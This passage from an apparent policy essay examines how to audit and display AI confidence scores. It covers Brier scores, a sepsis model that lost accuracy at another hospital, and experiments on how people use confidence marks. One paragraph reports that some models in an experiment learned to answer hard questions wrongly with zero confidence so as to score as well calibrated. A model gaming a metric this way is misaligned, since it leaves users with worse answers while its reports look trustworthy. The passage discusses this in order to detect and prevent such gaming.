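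Catching a product with inaccurate confidence takes far fewer answers than certifying an accurate one. About 35 answers are enough to check the 90% band to within 10 points. Khaitan and colleagues had only eight conjectures in the 80–89% band, and the model solved three of them. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 69%. The range is too wide to be a useful measurement, but all of it lies below the 82.5% that the model had stated. A regulator with a small budget could therefore run cheap checks on many products and save full audits for those that matter most.

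### Accurate in one hospital and wrong in another

An audit's results may not hold for people or questions outside its sample. Many American hospitals have used a model from Epic, a maker of health record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model with data from three health systems and reported an AUROC, the measure of discrimination described earlier, of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63 and judged the calibration poor as well. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

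The Michigan test doesn't isolate a single cause. The patients and the years were different, and the two tests may have differed in how they defined sepsis and timed its onset. Any of these differences can make a score less accurate. If a disease is rarer in the new hospital, a larger share of the alerts will be false, as with Disease X. If doctors there order a blood test only for very sick patients, having a result means something different than it did in the training data. Rescaling the score on local cases would fix only its calibration.

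A score that discriminates well can also stay accurate through some changes that make a uniform score wrong. Suppose products A and B move to a clinic where 80% of the questions are the harder kind, which both products get right 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy falls from 75% to 66%. Product A's marks of 90% and 60% are still correct, and it gives the lower mark more often. Product B still shows 75% on every answer, which is now 9 points too high. A's marks stay correct only if the questions are hard in a way that its score already detects. If they involve a new kind of difficulty, such as a drug released after the model was trained, A could show 90% on answers that are mostly wrong.

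Local checks are more useful than one large national test. A hospital that grades 35 answers from the 90% confidence band each quarter would notice a large failure within months, using about six hours of a pharmacist's time.

### How a firm could cheat, and how to catch it

A firm can pass a calibration test by measuring its product's average accuracy and printing that number on every answer, as product B does. The Brier score exposes the trick because it judges every answer by itself. A right answer marked 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. For the two products the averages are

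$$\text{A: }\;0.5\,(0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81)+0.5\,(0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36)=0.165$$

$$\text{B: }\;0.75\times0.0625+0.25\times0.5625=0.1875$$

A's score is lower by 0.0225, and that difference comes entirely from marking the better half of the answers higher than the worse half.

A product could cheat less obviously by showing 70% confidence on a random half of its answers and 80% on the rest. Its confidence would appear to vary with the question, and the calibration error would be only 0.05, which a lenient rule might allow. The Brier score would be 0.19, slightly worse than B's. Detecting this takes fairly little grading. With about 230 graded answers, an auditor would have an 80% chance of confirming that product A does better than a constant score, and a fake would fail the same test.

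The Brier score needs a comparison to be meaningful, because accurate products get low scores whatever they print. The product from the earlier example that is right 97% of the time and marks everything 99% scores 0.0295, far better than A. The right comparison is what the same product would have scored by always stating its own accuracy $a$, which is $a(1-a)$. For this product that is 0.0291, so its marks are slightly worse than a constant. The same calculation changes how some of the results from *ConfidenceBench* look:

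| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it had always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Opus 4.6 gets more of its score from its confidence and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more from answering correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were about as useful as showing the same number on every answer, and Flash-Lite's were much worse than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare every model with 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence. This baseline equals product B's score only by coincidence and is not a suitable pass mark for other products.

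An auditor also has to report accuracy alongside the Brier score. Otherwise a firm could deliberately make its product answer difficult questions wrongly with a confidence of zero, as some models in Tan and colleagues' experiments learned to do. Those confidence ratings would be perfectly accurate, but the woman asking about her dose would be worse off than if the product had given its best answer with an accurate confidence of 60%.

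## When an accurate score can improve a decision

Even if an audit confirms that product A's marks of 90% and 60% are accurate, they are useful only if they change what someone does in the right cases. Suppose product A marks half of the questions 90% and the other half 60%, and a pharmacist working without it answers 70% of the questions in each half correctly.

| What the pharmacist does | Right in the 90% half | Right in the 60% half | Right overall |
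|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the product | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Follows it at 90%, otherwise decides alone | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Without the marks, the pharmacist's best policy is to follow every answer, which gives 75% accuracy, so the marks add 5 percentage points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines the value of combining a person with an AI as the gain from choosing between them case by case instead of always following the better one. Product B's uniform 75% score has no value by this measure.

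Now suppose the questions that are hard for the product are also hard for the pharmacist, who is right on 85% of the questions where the product's answer is marked 90% and 55% of those where it is marked 60%. The pharmacist's average is still 70%, but following only the answers marked 90% now gives 72.5%. Always following the product still gives 75%, so the pharmacist does best to follow every answer and ignore the marks. This product's marks help only a user who would be right more than 60% of the time on the questions where its answer is marked 60%.

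Fewer users will meet that condition as products improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people use GPT-4o to help judge whether statements were true or false, then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. In that estimate, the best arrangement still left some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

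The woman with eleven drugs probably has no good answer of her own. If she can only choose between her guess and the chatbot's dose, she should take the chatbot's dose whether it is marked 60% or 90%. The score becomes useful when she can ask somebody else. If a pharmacist would be right 95% of the time and she asked only about answers marked 60%, she would get the right dose 92.5% of the time, with half as many phone calls as if she asked about every answer.

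In theory, an accurate score can't make the decisions of the pharmacist in the table worse, because she could ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this argument about information in general, but adds that people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. If the pharmacist followed only a random half of the answers marked 90%, overall accuracy would be 75%, and she would lose the whole benefit of the marks.

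### When one mistake is worse than another

These percentages count every mistake equally, but a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a needless biopsy. Let $p$ be the chance of cancer, $M$ the harm of missing it and $B$ the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy is the better choice when

$$pM>(1-p)B,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{B}{B+M}.$$

If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worth doing when the chance of cancer is above 1 in 20, or 5%. For a frail patient who might bleed dangerously, missing a cancer might be only four times as bad as a needless biopsy, which raises the threshold to 20%.

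The same accurate score should lead to opposite decisions when the relative harms of a missed cancer and a needless biopsy differ enough. Suppose software puts the chance of melanoma at 15% and displays "not melanoma, 85% confident". Among 100 such patients, skipping the biopsy would miss 15 cancers, while a biopsy for everyone would mean 85 needless ones. If a missed cancer does as much harm as 19 needless biopsies, the 15 missed cancers are equivalent to 285 needless biopsies, so a biopsy for everyone is better. If the patients are frail and a missed cancer does only as much harm as 4 needless biopsies, the missed cancers are equivalent to 60, so skipping the biopsy is better.

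A rule requiring a warning whenever confidence fell below 80% would therefore fail the first patient, who needs a biopsy but would see no warning. More precision doesn't always help, either. A change in the chance of melanoma from 30% to 60% should not change the biopsy decision for either patient, because both figures are above both thresholds.

### Why calibration may not be enough

Users often have their own view of a case, based partly on things the product doesn't know. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in such cases a perfectly calibrated score can leave every rational user making worse decisions than the available information allows.

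Their proof covers yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes. They assume that a rational user who would act at given levels of their own and the product's confidence would also act if either or both were higher. They then construct a case where the best policy breaks this pattern. Here is their smallest example, with illustrative numbers, for a doctor deciding whether to give a treatment. Each filled cell represents a sixth of the patients and shows how many of them would benefit.

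| Doctor's own confidence | Product shows 40% | Product shows 50% | Product shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The product is perfectly calibrated, since the cells in each column average to the number it shows. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 20%, 50% and 60% of patients benefit at its three levels. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only the patients in the three 80% cells, and this policy is right 80% of the time.

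But when the product shows 50%, that policy treats patients when the doctor is moderately confident and refuses them when the doctor is very confident. A reversal like this could happen if the doctor's high confidence came from a symptom that, in patients with the middle score, is usually a side effect of another drug. No rational doctor would follow that policy without knowing the table. The best policy that fits the pattern treats everyone except the patients in the two 20% cells on the left, and is right 70% of the time.

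The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the product would first ask how confident the doctor is and then show the number in the matching cell. A doctor who treated whenever that number was above 50% would be right 80% of the time. This method requires enough data on users' own judgments, which a chatbot that answers immediately doesn't collect.

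The evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions with AI help when the AI's confidence fits their own. Two researchers examined 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task on which the AI's confidence fitted theirs best. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so the fit may not explain the result.

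*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI was calibrated by design. In one group, the game chose the visible cards so that, at a given AI estimate, players felt surer of red when red was less likely. In the two groups where players' confidence was better aligned with the AI's estimates, players who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often. A calibration test would not have revealed the problem, because the measured calibration error was lowest in the group with the worst alignment.

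That gap probably overstates what a developer could achieve, since the researchers created it by changing which cards people saw. When they kept the misleading cards and recalibrated the AI's estimates to fit the players' confidence, the improvement was only about 2 points. The theorem doesn't explain much of the larger gap, because the best result a rational player could get was almost the same in every group.

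Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, even when a person and an AI are both calibrated, any fixed rule for combining their probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. "Trust whoever is more confident" is such a rule, so a regulator could not offer it as safe advice beside every score. Their result leaves room for one arrangement with guarantees, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

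Software can choose which cases go to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software must then predict where the person will do better than the AI, and that it cannot fully learn to do this if the person relies on information the software doesn't receive.

### A less accurate product that helps more

Discrimination can matter more than accuracy, as Li and Steyvers show with a model of a user who follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right. The model assumes that the user knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and also knows their own accuracy. In its simplest version, the user is right with the same probability $h$ on every question. If the AI's overall accuracy is $a$, the user's final accuracy is

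$$h\,[\,a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\,]+a\,[\,1-\Phi(r)\,],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and $d$ is the gap between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on the logit scale. The first term covers the questions the user decides alone, and the second covers those where the user follows the AI and the AI is right.

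Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. Each person worked with one of five AI assistants. The last column below puts the participants' unaided accuracy into the formula:

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUROC) | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
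| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The assistant in the last row was less accurate than the people it helped, but they did better with it than other people did with the first three assistants. A regulator whose only requirement was a minimum accuracy could ban the more helpful product.

An AUROC of 0.99 is much higher than the 0.50 to 0.72 that Damani and colleagues measured for a small language model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial. On some tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. The advantage also disappears if users can do no better than guess, because they should then follow the AI every time, and only its accuracy matters.

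### Scores that exaggerate on purpose

Most people in these experiments did slightly worse than the formula, possibly because people give advice too little weight. A developer could try to correct for this by overstating the displayed confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this approach on the same four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later examined.

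They first recorded how people responded to advice with roughly calibrated confidence. Depending on the task, people adjusted their answers between 35% and 56% of the time. The researchers modelled this in two stages, predicting whether a person would respond at all and then how far they would move. They used the model to find the confidence display that should produce the best final answers. If the true confidence is $c$, the display shows

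$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\operatorname{logit}(c)+\beta)}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the exaggeration. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, for example, product A would show 96% instead of 90% and 80% instead of 60%. The recommended answers stay the same, and so does discrimination.

New American participants generally improved more with the exaggerated scores than with the original ones, especially on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was more accurate than most individuals, so trusting it more was more likely to help. The study included no experts and gave no feedback on individual answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and that the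 method is not ready for practical use.

### Truthful scores or better decisions

A limit on calibration error would ban the exaggerated scores but, given this result, a rule based on how well users decide might favour them.

A supporter of the second rule can argue that regulation exists to prevent wrong doses and missed cancers, and that an accurate number doesn't prevent them if people ignore it. Aviation already requires a deliberate distortion, since a navigation receiver's error bound is far wider than its usual error. Suppose again that the pharmacist follows only half of the answers marked 90% and none of those marked 60%, and is right 75% of the time overall. If exaggerated scores led the pharmacist to follow 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, accuracy would rise to 76.5%.

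A defender of truthful scores can reply that the same display would harm a pharmacist who takes the numbers at face value. This pharmacist is right 70% of the time alone, so when the display shows 80%, she follows the worse half of the answers too, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Exaggeration also misleads people when one kind of error is worse than the other. If the chance of melanoma is 8%, the software should show 92% confidence in "not melanoma", but the formula above would make it 97%. A patient who wants a biopsy if the risk is above 5% would then wrongly skip it. The receiver's bound is different because it errs towards caution and its definition is public.

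Exaggeration may also stop working. In an experiment with 200 people, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that users who got immediate feedback learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI. This gives both sides some support, because it suggests that exaggeration does little lasting good or harm when feedback is quick. The woman with the dosage question may never learn whether the answer was right, in which case she could not make the same correction.

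Companies' motives are a further reason for caution. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) models a designer who wants to influence a trusting user and may distort predictions up to a fixed calibration error. A company that earns more when people accept its answers has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, whether or not those people benefit. Even a calibration error limit of 0.05 would let product A show 95% and 65%.

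There are also truthful ways to help when people give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that people underused the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgment, which suggests showing users their own record of mistakes. When people had to make every decision, they did clearly better with the AI's calibrated estimate than with no help. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident worked better still, but that removes the human check that medical and aviation rules often rely on.

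A regulator could require truthful scores and also test whether users make better decisions with them, much as the FDA requires makers of smartwatch ECG apps to show that people understand the output. If a company's display failed that test, the company would have to change the layout or the training it gives users, not the score. If no truthful display passed, the regulator would still have to choose between truthful scores and better decisions.

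## What ordinary users do with displayed confidence

People without special training tend to follow advice more often when it comes with a high confidence score and less often when it comes with a low one. It is less clear that seeing the scores helps them get more answers right. Few of the best-known studies ran the experiment that would be most useful for judging a mandate, which is to give some people a product with a score and others the same product without one, then count the mistakes in each group.

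### Following the score without gaining from it

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who did not. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases they made 40 predictions, each time giving their own answer before choosing between it and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar individuals. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer, lost 2 cents for each wrong one, and learned the correct answer after every case.

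Showing confidence scores changed how participants used the AI but did not improve final accuracy. Participants who saw no scores relied on the AI about equally whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw scores chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the AI's prediction.

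The likely reason is that participants had little to add to the AI's answers. They were right 65% of the time alone, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI did better at every level of confidence. A low confidence score gave them a reason to use their own judgment on cases where they were even less reliable than the AI. Like the pharmacist who finds the same questions hard as the product does, they would have done best to follow the AI every time. Overriding it probably cost them money, since their average bonus of $1.16 corresponds to being right about 70% of the time, if only the 40 test cases counted toward it.

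Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI. This made little difference to how people used the AI. But withholding the fact barely lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases, from 84% to 83%.

The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as a gain of 2 percentage points. Each group of 36 people made 1,440 predictions, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is at least 3 percentage points, and more if some people are consistently better than others. But the researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI was unsure, which gave the confidence scores more chances to be useful than they would have in an ordinary mix of cases.

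### What a high mark does to a wrong answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports a much larger effect, but it addresses a different question. The researchers gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to exactly half the puzzles, still far more than the roughly 26% that people solved alone in a pilot. All the advice came with a statement, in Italian, that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

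In eight puzzles the confidence label matched the advice: correct advice was labelled high or wrong advice low. In seven the label was mismatched, and the other five had the middle label. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the advice (95% interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it was mismatched (95% interval 0 to 4).

The 20 points do not measure the benefit of displaying confidence, because the study had no condition that gave the same advice without a label. Fregosi and colleagues compared people's answers after advice with their own first answers, and some of the gain probably came from seeing any advice at all. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in how hard the puzzles were or how often the advice was right could have affected the result.

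The study also uses "calibrated" in an unusual way, to describe single answers. If a perfectly calibrated product marks 100 answers 85%, 15 of them will be wrong, and by this definition all 15 would count as miscalibrated. The results are easier to interpret as showing how each label affects people's response to right and wrong advice:

| Label on the advice | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer | Usefulness, from 1 to 4 |
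|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

The second and third columns compare the odds of the bad choice with the odds of the good one, so a figure above 1 means the bad choice was more common. People over-relied on the AI more when its label was high, and under-relied on it much more when its label was low. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with a low label, they usually stayed wrong. The labels don't explain everything, since people gave up right answers slightly more often with low labels than with medium ones, perhaps because of the particular puzzles.

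Even an accurate confidence score would therefore have some bad effects. Product A from the earlier example gives 250 wrong answers, with 50 marked 90% and 200 marked 60%. If people respond to these scores as they did to these labels, the display will make the errors marked 90% harder to catch and those marked 60% easier. It will also lead people to reject some of the 300 right answers marked 60%.

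Companies may have a reason to display high confidence, because people rated advice with a high-confidence label 0.61 points more useful than advice with a low-confidence one. Whether the label suited the advice made a difference of only 0.12 points.

A displayed score can also change users' confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which that confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. This makes people less useful as an independent check on the AI. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o described earlier, people also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. That saves time when the prediction is right, but it makes a confident error more likely to go unnoticed.

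### Can people tell when the score is wrong?

If users noticed that a product was overconfident, they could adjust for it, and regulators would have less reason to test calibration. Two online experiments tested this by asking people to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. People were right 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

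In the first experiment, participants got no feedback and generally took the scores at face value. The overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Both helped participants less than the AI with accurate scores did. Participants understandably failed to notice that the scores were off, because the AI made three mistakes on the ten practice photographs, where an average confidence of 80% implies two, and they couldn't count the mistakes without knowing the right answers.

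In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the right answers during practice. Most people could now recognise the problem. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice than people in the first experiment had, but they also rejected more right advice. The researchers' measure of under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. The AI's help improved this group's accuracy by 8 percentage points, which was not significantly different from the first experiment. People with the well-calibrated AI improved by 12.5 points.

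Participants who learned that the scores were wrong also trusted the AI's answers less, even though those answers were as accurate as in the other groups. The wording of the explanation may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. Participants also received the explanation and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and comparing two separately recruited experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups. The result is still a reason to doubt that a company could make up for a badly calibrated score by warning users about it. Correcting the score would be better, and if that isn't possible, the warning should at least say how often answers with that score are right.

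Even with feedback, users may not notice a moderate calibration error. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with real prediction software. In the first, 150 people saw the chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Participants learned the outcome each time. Calibrating the software cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but did not significantly change how much people trusted the predictions or how closely their choices followed them.

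People did respond when the scores were worthless. One group saw outcomes that the researchers had picked at random, so the scores did not predict them. This group trusted the software least, and its choices followed the scores less closely than those of a group that saw similar probabilities with real outcomes. Users may therefore notice scores that are unrelated to outcomes more readily than scores that are several points too high, and a regulator can't rely on users to catch the inflated scores.

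Nizri and colleagues also tested scores that they had altered to suit the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The researchers used the formula

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=0.71,$$

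where $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is how likely the event feels. By this formula 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. The researchers reversed the distortion, so that a calibrated 80% might appear on the screen as roughly 90%. People's choices then followed the scores significantly more closely than they followed the calibrated scores.

People can follow a score closely without deciding well, so this result is not good evidence for the exaggerated scores discussed in the previous section. In the loan experiment, participants won or lost up to 10 cents per loan, depending on how strongly they had approved or rejected it. The most profitable policy was to give the top rating to every loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment and the bottom rating to all the others. A participant who did this would rate loans with a 55% and a 95% chance identically, so their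 ratings would not track the scores very closely. Some of the increase may also be a statistical effect, because the altered scores are more spread out and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. Everyone in both experiments saw a score, so neither experiment shows whether displaying one is better than displaying none.

People learn much more when the score is highly informative and feedback is immediate. In the Li and Steyvers study discussed earlier, 200 participants did a deliberately narrow task. They watched moving dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after every judgment whether they had been correct.

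| The AI's confidence | Judgments correct, trials 1–10 | Judgments correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with scores that were consistently too high or too low as with the standard ones. They had much more trouble with the reversed score, where higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People started out assuming that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and many never gave up that assumption.

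Users would find it harder to learn how far to trust the scores in real products. The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the cases correctly. The language-model scores that Damani and colleagues tested were far worse at this. Chance also hides moderate errors in the scores from individual users. If a chatbot reports 90% confidence in its answers but is right 80% of the time, a user who checks 20 answers should find four wrong on average, instead of the two that the score implies. But about one user in five will find two or fewer and have no reason to suspect the score.

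### What "85%" means to the person who reads it

These experiments mostly assume that people know what the score refers to. Warren and colleagues found several different interpretations in their eight interviews, and they could lead to very different behaviour:

| How a user may interpret "85% confident" | What that user might then do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a 15% risk is too high |
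| 85% of the reply is accurate | Look for the wrong part and trust the rest |
| The reply is 85% faithful to its source | Trust it about as much as the source |
| The AI has already checked the answer | Skip any further checking |

Several interviewees switched between interpretations during the same conversation. Only the first interpretation matches what a confidence score means. The last is the most dangerous, because someone who holds it will see a high score as a substitute for checking. The study had eight interviewees, all aged 16 to 29, so it shows that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. A short explanation beside the number might prevent some of them.

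In the survey of 1,000 AI users, most respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided. Only 39 said they never checked. People may not know that they can ask for a rating, or they may sensibly doubt its value, so the fact that few ask doesn't prove that they would ignore a rating that appeared automatically.

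In the experiment, 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's reply was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the 100 mg in the right one. Some participants saw no reliability indicator. Others saw either a high or low confidence mark, in one of several forms such as a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for the chatbot's sources.

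Participants then rated the reply's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The average rating was 3.77 among those who saw a high-confidence mark and 3.62 among those who saw a low one. The gap of 0.15 is statistically clear in a sample this large, but it is only about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. Even people who saw a low mark rated the reply above the midpoint of the scale on average. Accuracy and trust ratings often did not differ between people who saw an indicator and people who saw none.

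Right replies also scored only about 0.15 higher than wrong ones, so the confidence mark affected people's opinions about as much as whether the reply was right. The mark could not have helped them tell right replies from wrong ones, because the researchers put high and low marks on both. An accurate product would usually give worse answers lower marks. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people react to a mark, but it doesn't measure how much an accurate one would help them.

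The researchers then revealed whether the reply was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the reply was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. A high mark on a wrong reply led to an especially large loss of trust. One interviewee, imagining such a case, said "I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's confidence marks should therefore err on the low side. A company can thus lose its users' trust through overconfidence, but only if they find out that the answer was wrong.

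All of these ratings are impressions. Nobody had to choose a dose, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone checked the reply, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would prevent mistakes. A small change in the average could also hide an important change in behaviour. A gap of 0.15 could mean that everybody lowered their rating slightly, or that one person in 20 lowered it by three points while the rest didn't change theirs. If that one person in 20 then called a pharmacist before taking five times the right dose, the mark would be worth displaying.

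### Why the results differ

Individual experiments are small or specialised, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no significant difference to either result.

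This is evidence against expecting a large benefit from confidence displays in general, but it is weaker evidence about a well-designed display on a particular product. The analysis compares experiments that showed confidence with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied enormously, so displays could have helped in some settings and done harm in others without changing the average much. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to confidence and explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That seems a reasonable research priority, but it doesn't settle whether regulators should require a display where a person will make the final decision anyway.

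The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from earlier research that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
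|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people who classified birds may have been better at recognising the AI's mistakes because they knew more about the task. This could explain why the census participants gained nothing from the confidence scores they saw. It also suggests that the same display could help users of a product for experts but not users of the consumer version.

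Feedback is another likely reason for the differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the right answers, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them was tentative.

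None of those experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the gap. The clearest pattern in the reanalysis also concerned explanations of the AI's answers, which were associated with better results when people had feedback and worse results when they didn't. Berger and colleagues did not show the same pattern for confidence scores, but it would fit the experiments above, in which people learned to correct a misleading score when they saw the truth after every trial and took one at face value when they didn't. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the census participants had it too and the scores still didn't improve their accuracy.

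The stakes were also low in all of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a right answer, Li and Steyvers paid 1 cent, and the participants who rated chatbot screenshots were judging somebody else's question. People whose own health is at risk might take a low score more seriously and call a pharmacist, or they might worry so much that they stop taking a drug they need. These experiments can't show which response would be more common.

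A regulator could commission a better test before requiring scores on consumer products. The test would randomly assign people to use the same product with or without its real confidence scores, let them check answers as they normally would, and record their final decisions. Suppose 75% of decisions are right without the scores and 80% are right with them, the same gain that product A's marks gave the pharmacist in the best case. The test would need about 1,100 people in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Recruiting about 2,200 people should be feasible, since Warren and colleagues recruited more than twice that many to rate screenshots.

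## What clinicians and pilots do with displayed confidence

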